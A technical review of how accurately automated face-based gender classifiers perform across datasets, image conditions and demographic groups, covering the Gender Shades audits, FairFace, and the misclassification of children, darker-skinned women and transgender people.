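The quality of LFW's gender labels depends on their source. One source is a published file of attribute values, but *MAAD-Face* points out that these are the outputs of a classifier. A test that uses them unchecked therefore measures agreement with that classifier. Shan reports a gender accuracy of 81.22% for the group that produced the file. Three people checked a sample of the file's attributes and agreed with 72% of the values, averaged over all attributes, although the figure for gender alone may be higher.

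Afifi and Abdelhamed made better gender labels, which the LFW home page links to. They combined the attribute values with a gender service's guesses from first names, then checked the male and female images by hand three times to remove errors. The page also lists about twenty known errors in the names, but in most of these the two people confused are of the same gender, so the errors hardly affect gender tests. LFW's creators ask researchers not to correct them, so that new results stay comparable with old ones.

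### Checking a reported figure

1. Find the number of test faces and compare it with the size of the full collection. Count faces that the program missed or refused as errors, or at least find out how many there were.
2. Check whether the classifier received a tight face crop, a loose one or the whole person.
3. Find out who assigned the labels, and whether they used records, names or appearance. Check what happened to unclear cases.
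4. Look for separate accuracies for women and men. Without them, the overall figure may not apply to a different mix.
5. Make sure that no person, and no copy of a photograph, is in both the training and the test set.
6. Ask which photographs the researchers used to choose the model, the threshold and the moment to stop training.
7. For a pretrained model, consider whether it may already know the people or the pictures.
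8. Convert percentages into numbers of errors. Treat a lead of a few dozen errors with caution, especially if the same people appear many times.
9. Compare the classifier's error rate with the estimated error rate of the labels. If they are similar, a higher score may not mean a better classifier.
10. Compare the test photographs with the ones the classifier will have to process in use.

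## Accuracy on new kinds of photographs

In 2015, Castrillón-Santana and colleagues trained a classifier on police photographs from MORPH. It scored 99.42% on other photographs from MORPH (a within-database test) but only 67.40% on faces from GROUPS, a collection of group photographs (a cross-database test). Cross-database tests are closer to real use, because people seldom run a classifier on the collection it was trained on.

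### Why accuracy falls

A new collection often contains a different mix of ages, which can change the overall accuracy just as a different mix of men and women does. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 96% of adults and 57% of children. If 12% of the faces are children's, its overall accuracy is 91.3%. On a school's photographs, with 60% children, its overall accuracy is 72.6%, although it is no worse at classifying either group. Anyone who knows the accuracy for each group and the new mix can predict this drop.

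Accuracy on the same kind of face can also change, because training gives weight to whatever separated men from women in the training photographs. A classifier that learned to rely on lipstick will do worse on passport photographs. Blur and low resolution weaken the features. Suppose a linear classifier has a constant of +0.2, and the shape of a woman's face adds −0.3. Her score is −0.1, so the output is "female". If blur halves the contribution of her face, her score becomes +0.05 and the output changes to "male". A man whose face adds +0.3 scores +0.35 after the same blur, so the output is still "male". As the features weaken, the constant determines the output in more cases, so errors can be concentrated in one class.

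### Training on one collection and testing on another

Dago-Casas, González-Jiménez and colleagues (2011), in *Single-and cross-database benchmarks for gender classification under unconstrained settings*, trained classifiers with hand-designed features on LFW and on GROUPS. Classifiers trained and tested on LFW reached 97.23% accuracy, but one trained on GROUPS scored only 89.77% on LFW, with nearly four times as many errors. Classifiers trained and tested on GROUPS reached at most 86.61%, and one trained on LFW scored 81.02% on GROUPS. The researchers had left low-resolution faces out of GROUPS, which made it easier to classify.

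Other early results were worse. A classifier trained on FERET's posed portraits scored 81.29% on a private collection called UCN, and one trained on MORPH scored 75.10% on LFW. A program that always outputs "male" would score about 77% on all of LFW. In *Face Gender Classification*, Andreu, García-Sevilla and Mollineda trained and tested classifiers on neutral, expressive and partly hidden faces in every combination. Castrillón-Santana and colleagues cite that study as evidence that classifiers trained on FERET do much worse on other collections.

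Castrillón-Santana and colleagues then ran their own system, which combines a CNN with hand-designed features, on every pairing of three complete collections. The last row of the table is calculated from the number of men in each collection.

| Trained on | Tested on GROUPS | Tested on LFW | Tested on MORPH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GROUPS | 97.23% | 98.00% | 93.46% |
| LFW | 90.14% | 98.06% | 93.54% |
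| MORPH | 67.40% | 88.70% | 99.42% |
| Nothing, always "male" | 48.4% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

The classifier trained on MORPH was the most accurate when tested on the same database and the least accurate when tested on others. MORPH's photographs were taken indoors in similar light and at similar resolution, many people appear several times, and 85% of the images show men. A classifier can do very well on these images without learning to handle small or turned faces. The eyes are on average 93 pixels apart in MORPH and 25 in GROUPS, where the faces are also turned much more.

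A classifier trained on GROUPS, on the other hand, was almost as accurate on LFW as one trained on LFW itself. Castrillón-Santana and colleagues see this as support for an earlier suggestion that the training data should include many kinds of people. But GROUPS also varies more in resolution and pose, so we can't tell from the experiment which kind of variety helped.

The two results of about 93.5% on MORPH are less impressive than they look, because always answering "male" scores 84.6%. Separate accuracy figures for women would be more informative. Castrillón-Santana and colleagues themselves saw no real evidence that accuracies of 97–98% would be maintained after deployment.

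### Children in group photographs

In their third experiment, Jia and colleagues trained their 16-layer network on the larger Bristol set of 5.3 million web faces and tested it on LFW and GROUPS. They did not align the faces this time. The error counts below are calculated from the accuracies.

| Test faces | Number | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 13,061 | 98.69% | 171 |
| GROUPS, all | 28,163 | 91.34% | 2,439 |
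| GROUPS, eyes at least 20 pixels apart | 16,368 | 91.80% | 1,342 |
| GROUPS, older than 12 | 24,743 | 96.10% | 965 |

The 57% accuracy on children comes from subtracting the last row from the second, which leaves 3,420 faces and 1,474 errors. This assumes that one trained network produced both figures, which fits the description of the experiment, since the researchers used LFW for validation whenever they tested on GROUPS. The paper's text gives the size of GROUPS as 28,231 instead of 28,163, but using the larger number raises the result only to 58%.

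The same subtraction for face size leaves 11,795 small faces with 1,097 errors, or 90.7% accuracy. Accuracy was only about one point lower for small faces than for large ones, but 39 points lower for children than for everyone else. Most of the accuracy gap between LFW and GROUPS comes from children, who are rare in LFW.

Gender classification algorithms misclassify many young children even in good photographs. Ngan and Grother (2015), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms*, tested nine algorithms from six organisations for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their visa photographs included 22,583 children aged ten or younger, photographed from the front in controlled light. The best algorithm for this age group classified about 80% of the children correctly. The algorithm with the highest accuracy overall,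 96.5% on nearly a million visa and police photographs, was right about 68.0% of the girls and 72.1% of the boys in this age group. Three other algorithms classified most of the children as female, and were right about at least 87% of the girls but only 16–25% of the boys.

Training on children probably helps. The Bristol images came from searches for the names of people in film and television, most of whom are adults. The system that Castrillón-Santana and colleagues trained on GROUPS was 97.23% accurate on the whole collection, which means it made about 780 errors. Even if all of these were on the 3,420 children, it would have classified 77% of them correctly. But 97.23% is much higher than the accuracy of the system's two parts, 90.85% and 92.90%, so it would be good to see the result repeated.

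Accuracy is also lower for elderly women. The best NIST algorithm correctly classified 97.3% of women in their twenties and 82.5% of women in their eighties, while the worst algorithm's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 47.0%. Accuracy on men changed much less.

### Surveillance images

Roxo and Proença (2021), in *Is Gender “In-the-Wild” Inference Really a Solved Problem?*, trained a face classifier on Adience and tested it on faces from three collections of pedestrian images, PETA, PA-100K and RAP. They used only images of people facing the camera. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies for men and women, so guessing scores 50%.

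| Tested on | Trained on Adience | Trained on PETA | Trained on PA-100K | Trained on RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | 94.83% | 64.96% | 75.62% | 75.49% |
| PETA | 65.56% | 91.16% | 72.52% | 68.09% |
| PA-100K | 55.55% | 74.60% | 84.71% | 68.32% |
| RAP | 77.85% | 82.43% | 79.72% | 95.31% |

The Adience classifier's accuracy fell by 39 points on PA-100K. A classifier trained on faces from PA-100K scored 84.71% there, so the images contain much more information about gender than the Adience classifier could use. About 29 of the 39 points are due to the mismatch between training and test images, and the other ten are due to PA-100K being harder. The mismatch may account for somewhat less than 29 points if the same people or cameras appear in both the training and test parts of PA-100K. On RAP, the mismatch accounts for the whole loss.

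Some of the mismatch may come from how the images were cropped. The Adience faces were aligned, whereas Roxo and Proença located the pedestrians' heads from their ears and cut out a box two ninths of the body's height. A classifier trained on faces with the eyes in one place will do badly if they are somewhere else, even in a sharp picture.

Training on difficult images does not guarantee high accuracy on easier ones. PETA has the lowest image quality of the three pedestrian collections, but a classifier trained on it scored only 64.96% on Adience, where the faces are easier. Training on GROUPS probably worked well for LFW because GROUPS contains many faces like those in LFW, not simply because its images are difficult.

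To find out which properties of an image matter most, Roxo and Proença ran five models on whole-body pictures from the three collections. They gave each picture a 1 if all five models were right and a 0 otherwise. They then calculated Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among the factors that contributed to it. From most to least important, the factors were:

1. resolution
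2. how clearly the lower body was visible
3. how clearly the upper body was visible
4. blur
5. how clearly the face was visible
6. brightness
7. pose (front, side or back)

The visibility scores, which roughly measure occlusion, came from a program that locates body parts. Brightness mattered mainly in dark pictures.

All these effects were small. On the scale from 0 to 1, even resolution had an average effect below about 0.02, and the pictures that all five models got right were hardly sharper or brighter than the rest. Each model was tested on pictures from the same database it was trained on, so their quality was similar. The much larger losses in the table occur when picture quality differs between training and use.

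The low rank of pose doesn't apply to face classifiers. When someone is walking away from the camera, a whole-body model can use their hair and clothes, but a face classifier has no face to classify.

Using the body as well as the face improves accuracy within a collection, but accuracy still drops on a different collection. In *YinYang-Net* (2021), the same researchers report an accuracy of 91.13% for faces from PETA, 92.49% for whole bodies and 93.45% for a model that combines the two. When they trained the combined model on front-facing people from RAP, it scored 97.07% on RAP and 73.51% on PETA.

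### Noise, blur and compression

Researchers can also damage photographs on purpose, which keeps the people the same and changes only the image. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested commercial face services this way and measured how much the odds of a wrong gender estimate (the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones) increased. The table shows how much each kind of damage multiplied these odds on Adience and on the Casual Conversations videos.

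| Damage | Adience | Casual Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise (three kinds) | 147–149 | 6.8–7.9 |
| JPEG compression | 47 | 1.4 |
| Blur as if through frosted glass | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Motion blur | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Zoom blur | 2.7 | 29 |

The effects on Adience are too large to come from gender misclassification alone. If a service got 1% of undamaged pictures wrong, multiplying its odds of an error by 147 would make it wrong on 60% of damaged ones, which is worse than guessing. The errors probably include damaged pictures in which the services failed to detect a face.

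Tests of face detection support this explanation. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) tested six detection models on pictures damaged in the same ways. On Adience, five of the six did worst with noise. On Casual Conversations, all six did worst with zoom blur and best with frosted-glass blur, the same extremes as for gender classification. Zoom blur smears a picture more towards its edges, so it may do less harm in Adience, where faces are nearer the centre.

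Therefore, no single ranking of the kinds of image damage holds for all photographs. A user who expects heavily compressed or noisy images has to test on such images, and should first check whether the detector still works on them.

Using several pictures of the same person can recover some of the lost accuracy. When Ngan and Grother gave the NIST algorithms four police photographs of a person instead of one, all taken within a year, the error rate fell by up to half, depending on the algorithm.

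### Three free tools on the same faces

Many people who need a gender classifier download an existing one. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* compared three such classifiers, FairFace, InsightFace and DeepFace, on 739 studio portraits from the Chicago Face Database and on 40,000 generated faces.

| Tool | Portraits | Errors | Generated faces | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 97.04% | 22 | 99.20% | 320 |
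| InsightFace | 86.74% | 98 | 77.51% | 8,996 |
| DeepFace | 81.46% | 137 | 81.28% | 7,488 |

InsightFace and DeepFace scored surprisingly low on studio portraits, which should be easy to classify. Training on web photographs can't be the whole reason, because FairFace was also trained on web photographs. *FairFace* (2019), the paper that introduced it, found that its classifier did better on photographs from new sources than classifiers trained on other collections.

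Wrong labels can't be the main reason either. Generated faces are labelled with the gender requested in the prompt, which the image generator can get wrong. But FairFace's predictions matched 99.20% of these labels and 97.04% of the labels for the portraits. Unless FairFace made the same mistakes, fewer than 1% of the labels for generated faces and 3% of those for portraits are wrong, while the other two tools' predictions didn't match 13–22% of the labels.

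The software settings could be responsible. The description of the comparison omits software versions, detector settings and separate accuracies for women and men. For InsightFace, it cites a paper on reconstructing face geometry, which doesn't identify the gender classifier. If a tool's detector cropped the portraits differently from the faces the tool was trained on, accuracy could fall for the same reason as with the pedestrians.

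The most likely explanation is that InsightFace and DeepFace are biased towards the label "male". *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), which shares two authors with the comparison, ran the same three tools on other generated faces. DeepFace correctly classified at least 98.5% of the men in every condition. Among women generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, it was right about 68.7% of those described as "happy" and 11.3% of those described as "unhappy". InsightFace scored 84.8% and 28.5% on the same two groups.

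Portraits made for psychology experiments usually have neutral expressions, so a tool that relies on a smile to recognise a woman would do badly on them. If half of the 739 portraits show women and DeepFace classified nearly all the men correctly, it misclassified about 37% of the women. Expression may not be the only cause, because the image generator may also have given its "unhappy" women heavier or older features. Separate accuracies for women and men on the portraits would show whether the tools are biased towards "male" there too. If they are, moving the threshold could correct many of the errors, as it did for CLIP on pictures of eyes.

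Accuracy on generated faces is little guide to accuracy on real ones. A fifth of the prompts were for a boy or girl under ten, and FairFace still scored 99.20% overall. When prompted for a girl, an image generator probably adds the hair and clothes that viewers expect, which many real children lack. The ranking of the tools also changed, with InsightFace beating DeepFace by five points on the portraits but losing to it by almost four on the generated faces.

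### Faces that the detector misses

Published accuracies often leave out undetected faces, just as the 2024 comparison left out the pictures that ChatGPT refused. In the NIST test, one algorithm scored 90.8% but gave no answer for 15.5% of the images, so it labelled only 76.7% of all images correctly. Another scored 88.1% and gave no answer for 0.3%, so it labelled 87.8% of all images correctly. The algorithm with the higher published accuracy was the worse choice for anyone who needs a label for every photograph. Ngan and Grother themselves warn about this effect.

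Even a few undetected faces can matter in a close comparison. *DAGER* (2017), from the company Sighthound, reports 91.00% accuracy for its own classifier on Adience and 90.86% for Microsoft's. Microsoft's service had found no face in 193 of the 17,492 images, and Sighthound removed these "to be fair to Microsoft". Counting them as errors lowers Microsoft's score to 89.9% and widens the gap from 0.14 to about 1.1 percentage points. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020) also ignored the roughly 0.5% of images in which two commercial services found no face.

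Detectors mostly miss small, blurred and hidden faces, which are also hard to classify. A better detector can therefore lower the published accuracy. Suppose a detector finds 800 of 1,000 faces and the classifier labels 98% of them correctly, or 784. A better detector finds another 150, and the classifier labels 80% of these correctly, or 120. The system now labels 904 faces correctly instead of 784, but its accuracy on detected faces has dropped from 98% to 95.2%.

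Some tests skip face detection. Jia and colleagues located the faces in GROUPS from eye positions supplied with the collection, so the 91.34% includes no missed faces. A complete system would probably miss some of the small ones. In *YinYang-Net*, Roxo and Proença show surveillance images in which three common detectors fail. One, MTCNN, found faces only in the better pictures. Another, EXTD, found more faces but also marked more places where there were none.

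*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* used the face detector that comes with FairFace and replaced images without a detectable face until it had 1,000 for each generator and emotion. The detector rejected 29.1% of the images that the generator Wan2.1 produced for the word "fearful". Several generators often drew frightened people with their hands over their faces, so the final collection shows only those whose faces were detectable.

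### Testing a classifier on the photographs it will process

Nobody can work out a classifier's accuracy on a new collection from its score on LFW or GROUPS. A sample of a few hundred faces from the new collection gives a better answer:

1. Draw photographs at random from the whole collection before running any face detector. Keep the blurred and dark ones. If some people appear very often, draw people first and then one photograph of each.
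2. Decide what the label means. If it means perceived gender, have at least two people label every visible face without seeing the classifier's output, and let them answer "can't tell". If it means the gender people report, ask them or use records of what they reported.
3. Run the classifier exactly as it will run in use, with the same version, detector, crop and threshold, and write these settings down.
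4. For women and men separately, count the faces that the program labelled correctly, labelled wrongly and didn't find. Report the "can't tell" faces separately, with the labels the program gave them.
5. Calculate a margin of error for each gender. At 95% accuracy, 400 faces give a margin of about two points, and 50 faces give about six. If few of the photographs show women, keep drawing until there are enough.
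6. If the errors fall mostly on one gender, choose a new threshold on half of the sample and test it on the other half.
7. Repeat the test when the source of the photographs or the software changes.

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* followed part of this procedure in its validation. It tested FairFace on images from the eight generators it studied, 100 for each combination of gender, race and age. But the validation prompts specified a gender, while the main study's prompts referred only to "a person". Generators may produce more ambiguous faces when the prompt doesn't specify a gender, so FairFace's accuracy in the main study could be lower than 99.20%. Having people label a random sample of the main study's images would have tested this.

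The result of such a test fits in a small table. These numbers are invented:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Faces in the sample | 400 | 400 |
| Labelled correctly | 340 | 372 |
| Labelled wrongly | 28 | 8 |
| Not found | 32 | 20 |
| Accuracy on faces found | 92.4% | 97.9% |
| Share of all faces labelled correctly | 85.0% | 93.0% |

The classifier's overall accuracy of 95.2% covers only the faces that the detector found. The full table also shows that 15% of the women are labelled wrongly or not at all. More than half of these failures come from the detector, so a new classification threshold could not correct them.

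## Error rates for different groups of people

In 2017, Microsoft's face service correctly labelled the gender of 93.7% of 1,270 members of parliament, but it mislabelled about one in five of the women with darker skin. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found this by calculating error rates for each combination of gender and skin type.

The smaller a group's share of a dataset, the less its errors lower the average accuracy. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the parliamentarians, but only 7.4% of the people in Adience and 4.4% of those in IJB-A, a US government collection of public figures. If its error rate for each group had stayed the same, the service would have been 97.3% accurate on Adience's mix of people and 97.8% accurate on IJB-A's.

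### A test set of parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru chose parliamentarians because their names are known and governments publish their portraits under permissive licences. They picked countries with many women in parliament, three in Africa (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three in Europe (Finland, Iceland and Sweden). A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which doctors use to estimate the risk of skin cancer. The researchers called types I to III "lighter" and types IV to VI "darker". They based the gender labels on names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance.

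Three commercial services, including Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii, were tested on the portraits in April and May 2017. The table gives the share of each group that each service misclassified.

| Group | People | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
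| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| All | 1,270 | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |

(The 6.0% for Face++ is probably a misprint, because the paper's totals for women and for lighter-skinned people both imply nearly 10%.)

Microsoft's service made about 80 errors, 56 of them on darker-skinned women. It misclassified 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people, which are both about half its error rate for darker-skinned women.

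These were also easy photographs. The parliamentarians faced the camera in steady light, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on ordinary pictures.

### The companies' replies and the second test

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, two months before the findings became public. All three released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

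| Service | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Both tests used the same portraits, so most of the errors Microsoft and Face++ made in 2017 were avoidable. Microsoft and IBM suggested that more varied training data had helped, but outsiders couldn't check what else the companies had changed. The first paper also contained enough detail to rebuild the test set, so a company could have tuned its service to these portraits. A new set of faces would have been a better test of the improvement.

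IBM reported an error rate of only 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test. It counted only results with a confidence score of at least 99%, which left out the faces that were difficult for its service to classify. Raji and Buolamwini counted every label, so their figure and IBM's can both be correct.

### The dispute with Amazon

Amazon rejected the findings in January 2019. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran the company's AI cloud services, made four main objections:

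1. Gender classification is facial analysis. Police use facial recognition, which matches faces and relies on different technology and training data.
2. The researchers used an old version of Amazon's service, Rekognition, which the company had improved in November 2018.
3. They didn't report a confidence threshold.
4. Amazon had tested the new version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and had found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

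Amazon was right that an error rate for gender labels doesn't measure how often a system matches the wrong person. ITIF, a think tank, made the same distinction in *Note to Press* (2019) and criticised journalists for ignoring it. Buolamwini replied that all systems that analyse faces need testing for bias, and that police can use a gender label to narrow a search. Later in 2019, NIST tested face matching directly. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces.

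The second objection was weaker because the researchers ran their test in August 2018 and couldn't have used a version from November. According to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, Buolamwini also pointed out that customers may keep using old versions, and asked how many had switched.

Amazon recommended a 99% confidence threshold for police use of face matching, not for gender labels. A threshold would have removed some errors by having the classifier give no label when it was uncertain, but a classifier can also be confident and wrong. Some customers didn't use a threshold. A sheriff's office in Oregon that used Rekognition told reporters, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold."

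Amazon's own test was large enough to detect a gap like the one in the audit, since a 31% error rate among 1,000 African American women would have been obvious. The new version may therefore have been much better, or Amazon's pictures may have been easier to classify. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because the company published neither the images nor the error rates. Amazon also ran its face matching on photographs from parliamentary websites, but didn't publish a gender error rate for them, although that would have been the most direct reply to the audit.

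Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* reported that about 45 researchers had signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. They also criticised the service for recognising only two genders.

### Image quality and skin tone

Almost all the darker-skinned people in the parliament test came from African parliaments and most of the lighter-skinned people from European ones, so cameras, lighting, hairstyles and face shapes could also have differed between the two groups.

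To check the effect of image quality, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately, because its parliament had both darker- and lighter-skinned members and its portraits were sharp and consistent. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there but no one in the other groups. The other two services also did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 33.1% and 36.0%. Poor images from particular countries therefore can't be the main cause of the higher error rates for darker-skinned women. But only 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so an error rate of 10% in that group could have gone unnoticed.

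Image quality could still matter in other photographs. Camera makers often choose default settings that suit lighter skin, and an underexposed face has less visible detail.

Changing only the colour of a face is a more direct test of skin tone. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* lightened and darkened the skin in existing photographs and found that skin tone wasn't what drove the errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues generated matched faces that differed in one attribute at a time, and had people check how the faces looked. They found that hair and age affected the errors, but skin colour didn't. These experiments make it unlikely that classifiers simply treat dark skin as a sign of a man. They can't rule out an effect of bad exposure, because recolouring a well-lit face doesn't remove the detail that a badly set camera would lose.

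### Hair, make-up and face shape

Since hair doesn't explain the whole gap, the 2018 study also examined which parts of the face its classifier relied on. It found evidence that differences in lips, eyes and cheeks were behind the gap, and that make-up on the lips and eyes made the classifier much more likely to label a face "female". So a woman without make-up is more likely to be misclassified, especially if her features resemble those of the men in the training set.

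*Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* also points to face shape. It tested several CNNs, and all were least accurate on Black women. Measurements of facial landmarks suggested that this was because Black women's and Black men's faces were more alike in shape. This evidence is only correlational. Which shapes a classifier treats as male also depends on its training faces, so an explanation based on face shape doesn't rule out one based on training data.

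### Training data and thresholds

Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the training data contained too few faces with the features, hairstyles and make-up common among darker-skinned women. The companies' quick improvement fits this explanation, as does the study of CNNs, in which unbalanced training data widened the gaps between groups. But accuracy was lowest for Black women even when the data was balanced, so balancing the data only narrows the gaps.

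The decision threshold can widen the gap in error rates between groups. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, which suggests that its threshold was skewed towards "male". If the scores for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, a better threshold would have brought both error rates to about 8%. The same calculation for IBM gives about 22% for both, so its scores for the two groups must have overlapped much more, and changing the threshold can't remove that overlap.

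A classifier with a single threshold can also misclassify women more often in one group and men more often in another. *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification* (Krishnan, 2025) describes a classifier trained on CelebA's celebrity photos and tested on FairFace. It correctly classified 89.5% of Black men and 64.2% of Black women, but 79.8% of East Asian men and 88.0% of East Asian women. Moving the threshold towards "female" would help Black women and hurt East Asian men. The same classifier scored 98.4% on CelebA, where the results were not separated by race.

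### What FairFace changed

FairFace is a dataset designed to include similar numbers of faces from seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Most of its pictures come from Flickr rather than from lists of celebrities. On photographs from new sources, the accuracy of a classifier trained on it differed by less than one percentage point between men and women, and between White and non-White people. Classifiers trained on three older collections did worse on women and on non-White people.

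*Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, the January 2026 study of generated faces, contains a more recent comparison. For Black women generated without any further description, *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* reports these accuracies:

| Tool | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | at least 95.5% | at least 95.5% |
| InsightFace | 39.5% | 58.5% |
| DeepFace | 32.5% | 58.5% |

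The balanced data probably explains part of FairFace's lead, but the tools also differ in their networks, crops and thresholds. To isolate the effect of balance, researchers would have to train the same network separately on balanced and unbalanced samples of equal size from the same source.

A collection of face images balanced by race can still be unbalanced in other ways. For example, it can have as many Black women as White women but few Black women with short hair.

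### Training with captions

Krishnan tried to make a classifier fairer, without using race labels or collecting more faces, by also training it on captions. A caption describes a face in more detail than the single word "male" or "female", so Krishnan expected the network to learn more general features. An existing captioning model, BLIP, wrote a caption for each CelebA picture.

In the more successful of the two methods, called image-text fusion, training works as follows:

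1. An image network converts the face into features, and a text network does the same with the caption.
2. A small extra network learns to predict the caption's features from the face's features.
3. Another network combines the features of the face and the caption, and the classifier learns to predict gender from the result.

New photographs don't need captions, because the extra network supplies the missing text features. The second method gives the classifier an additional training task, which is to judge whether a caption matches a picture. Some captions contain the wrong gender on purpose.

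These are the results on FairFace. The last column is the standard deviation of accuracy across the 14 combinations of gender and race, so a lower number means accuracy is more equal across these groups.

| Training | Black women | Black men | All | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 64.2% | 89.5% | 84.3% | 7.8 |
| CLIP with captions | 80.1% | 80.4% | 87.2% | 4.8 |
| Image-text fusion | 77.0% | 85.0% | 87.7% | 4.2 |

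Captions clearly helped, but the new method was only slightly better than CLIP trained on the same pictures and captions, and it was worse for Black women. Both methods also lost accuracy on Black men. The spread in accuracy between groups can therefore shrink partly because a method gets worse on a group it had classified well, so anyone who reports the spread should also report the accuracy for every group.

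The gains from fusion differed between test sets. On UTKFace, fusion raised accuracy on Asian men from 68.8% to 84.1% but lowered it on Asian women from 93.5% to 89.2%. On DiveFace, fusion scored 97.2% overall, compared with 97.1% for an older method that also used captions.

Captions written from CelebA's list of attributes, such as "pointy nose" or "wearing lipstick", worked less well than BLIP's. Krishnan suggests that such lists are incomplete and include details unrelated to gender.

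The choice of training photographs probably matters more than any of these methods. Zero-shot CLIP, which was trained on far more varied pictures than those in CelebA, was about 97% accurate on FairFace.

### Women described as unhappy or unattractive

Groups can also differ in expression and grooming. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* generated 26,400 faces with prompts such as "Front photo of a happy Asian woman", with 200 pictures for each combination of description, race and gender. It then cropped the pictures to the face and ran the three free tools on them.

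InsightFace and DeepFace misclassified the gender of most "unhappy" women generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, and did worse with the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. For version 3.5, InsightFace correctly classified 12.3% of the "unhappy" women and DeepFace 9.7%. InsightFace correctly classified 49.2% of the "unattractive" women. FairFace's accuracy was at least 88.7% for every description.

InsightFace did worst on Black women. It correctly classified 10.0% of those described as unattractive and 1.0% of those described as unhappy (two of 200 pictures). Random guessing would be right about half the time, so InsightFace must have treated something in these pictures as strong evidence that the person was a man.

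The expression itself may not have caused the errors, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 also made "unhappy" women look older and less groomed, and gave them no make-up. Unlike the experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, this one changed several attributes at once. Wrong labels from the prompts can't have caused most of the errors, because FairFace labelled most of the same faces "female". Photographs of the same women with different expressions, with and without make-up, would separate the effect of expression from that of make-up.

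### Test photographs taken with consent

Collecting more faces from underrepresented groups can do harm. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warn that audits of face analysis can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. IBM, for example, responded to criticism of its service by compiling a million faces from Flickr, and the people in the pictures had not agreed to this use.

In November 2025, Sony AI published FHIBE, a test collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, all of whom gave consent and received payment. The participants reported their own pronouns, ancestry and age, so researchers don't have to guess these from appearance. Some models that Sony tested were less accurate for people who use "she/her", and its researchers traced this to a greater variety of hairstyles among them.

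With self-reported pronouns, researchers can measure how often a classifier's output conflicts with how people want to be referred to. But pronouns aren't quite the same as gender identity, and 1,981 people are too few for precise results on small groups. People who agree to a paid photo session may also differ from those who appear in web pictures.

### Transgender and non-binary people

Gender Shades and FairFace did not record who was transgender, so they don't give error rates for transgender people. Quaresmini and Zanotti report results from a 2019 test of four commercial services on photographs that people had posted with hashtags about their own gender, 350 for each hashtag.

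| Service | #transman | #transwoman | #man | #woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 61.7% | 90.6% | 95.4% | 99.4% |
| Clarifai | 76.0% | 77.4% | 98.3% | 95.1% |
| IBM | 71.4% | 94.3% | 97.4% | 98.6% |
| Microsoft | 72.8% | 87.1% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Average | 70.5% | 87.3% | 97.6% | 98.3% |

On average, the services misclassified 29.5% of the photographs of trans men, about twelve times the rate for photographs tagged #man. Every answer for non-binary people was wrong because the services could only output "male" or "female". People who use these hashtags may not be typical of all transgender people, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

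Quaresmini and Zanotti argue that better training can't fully solve this problem. A person's gender depends on how they identify, and a face shows at most physical features and gender expression, which often match gender identity but don't determine it. A third class wouldn't be enough either, because non-binary people have no common appearance and some people reject all such categories.

The errors can also hurt people who are already often misgendered. In a survey that Quaresmini and Zanotti cite, 59% of non-binary participants said they were misgendered every day. Some critics therefore want to ban the technology.

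The main reply is that some uses don't require knowing anyone's gender identity. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* used FairFace to count how often image generators draw people who look male or female. A generated person has no gender identity, so only perceived gender can be measured. One can make a similar argument for a study of how a newspaper portrays men and women, although the photographs show real people. The reply doesn't work when a program uses the inferred gender to address a person or make a decision about them.

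The two positions are compatible, because a classifier can be a good measure of how viewers perceive faces and still be unsuitable for assigning a gender to individuals.

### Letting people correct the output

Quaresmini and Zanotti propose letting people overrule the classifier. In their prototype, the program displays its label and gives the person five seconds to enter "man", "woman" or "non-binary". The person's answer is final. If they don't answer, the program keeps its label.

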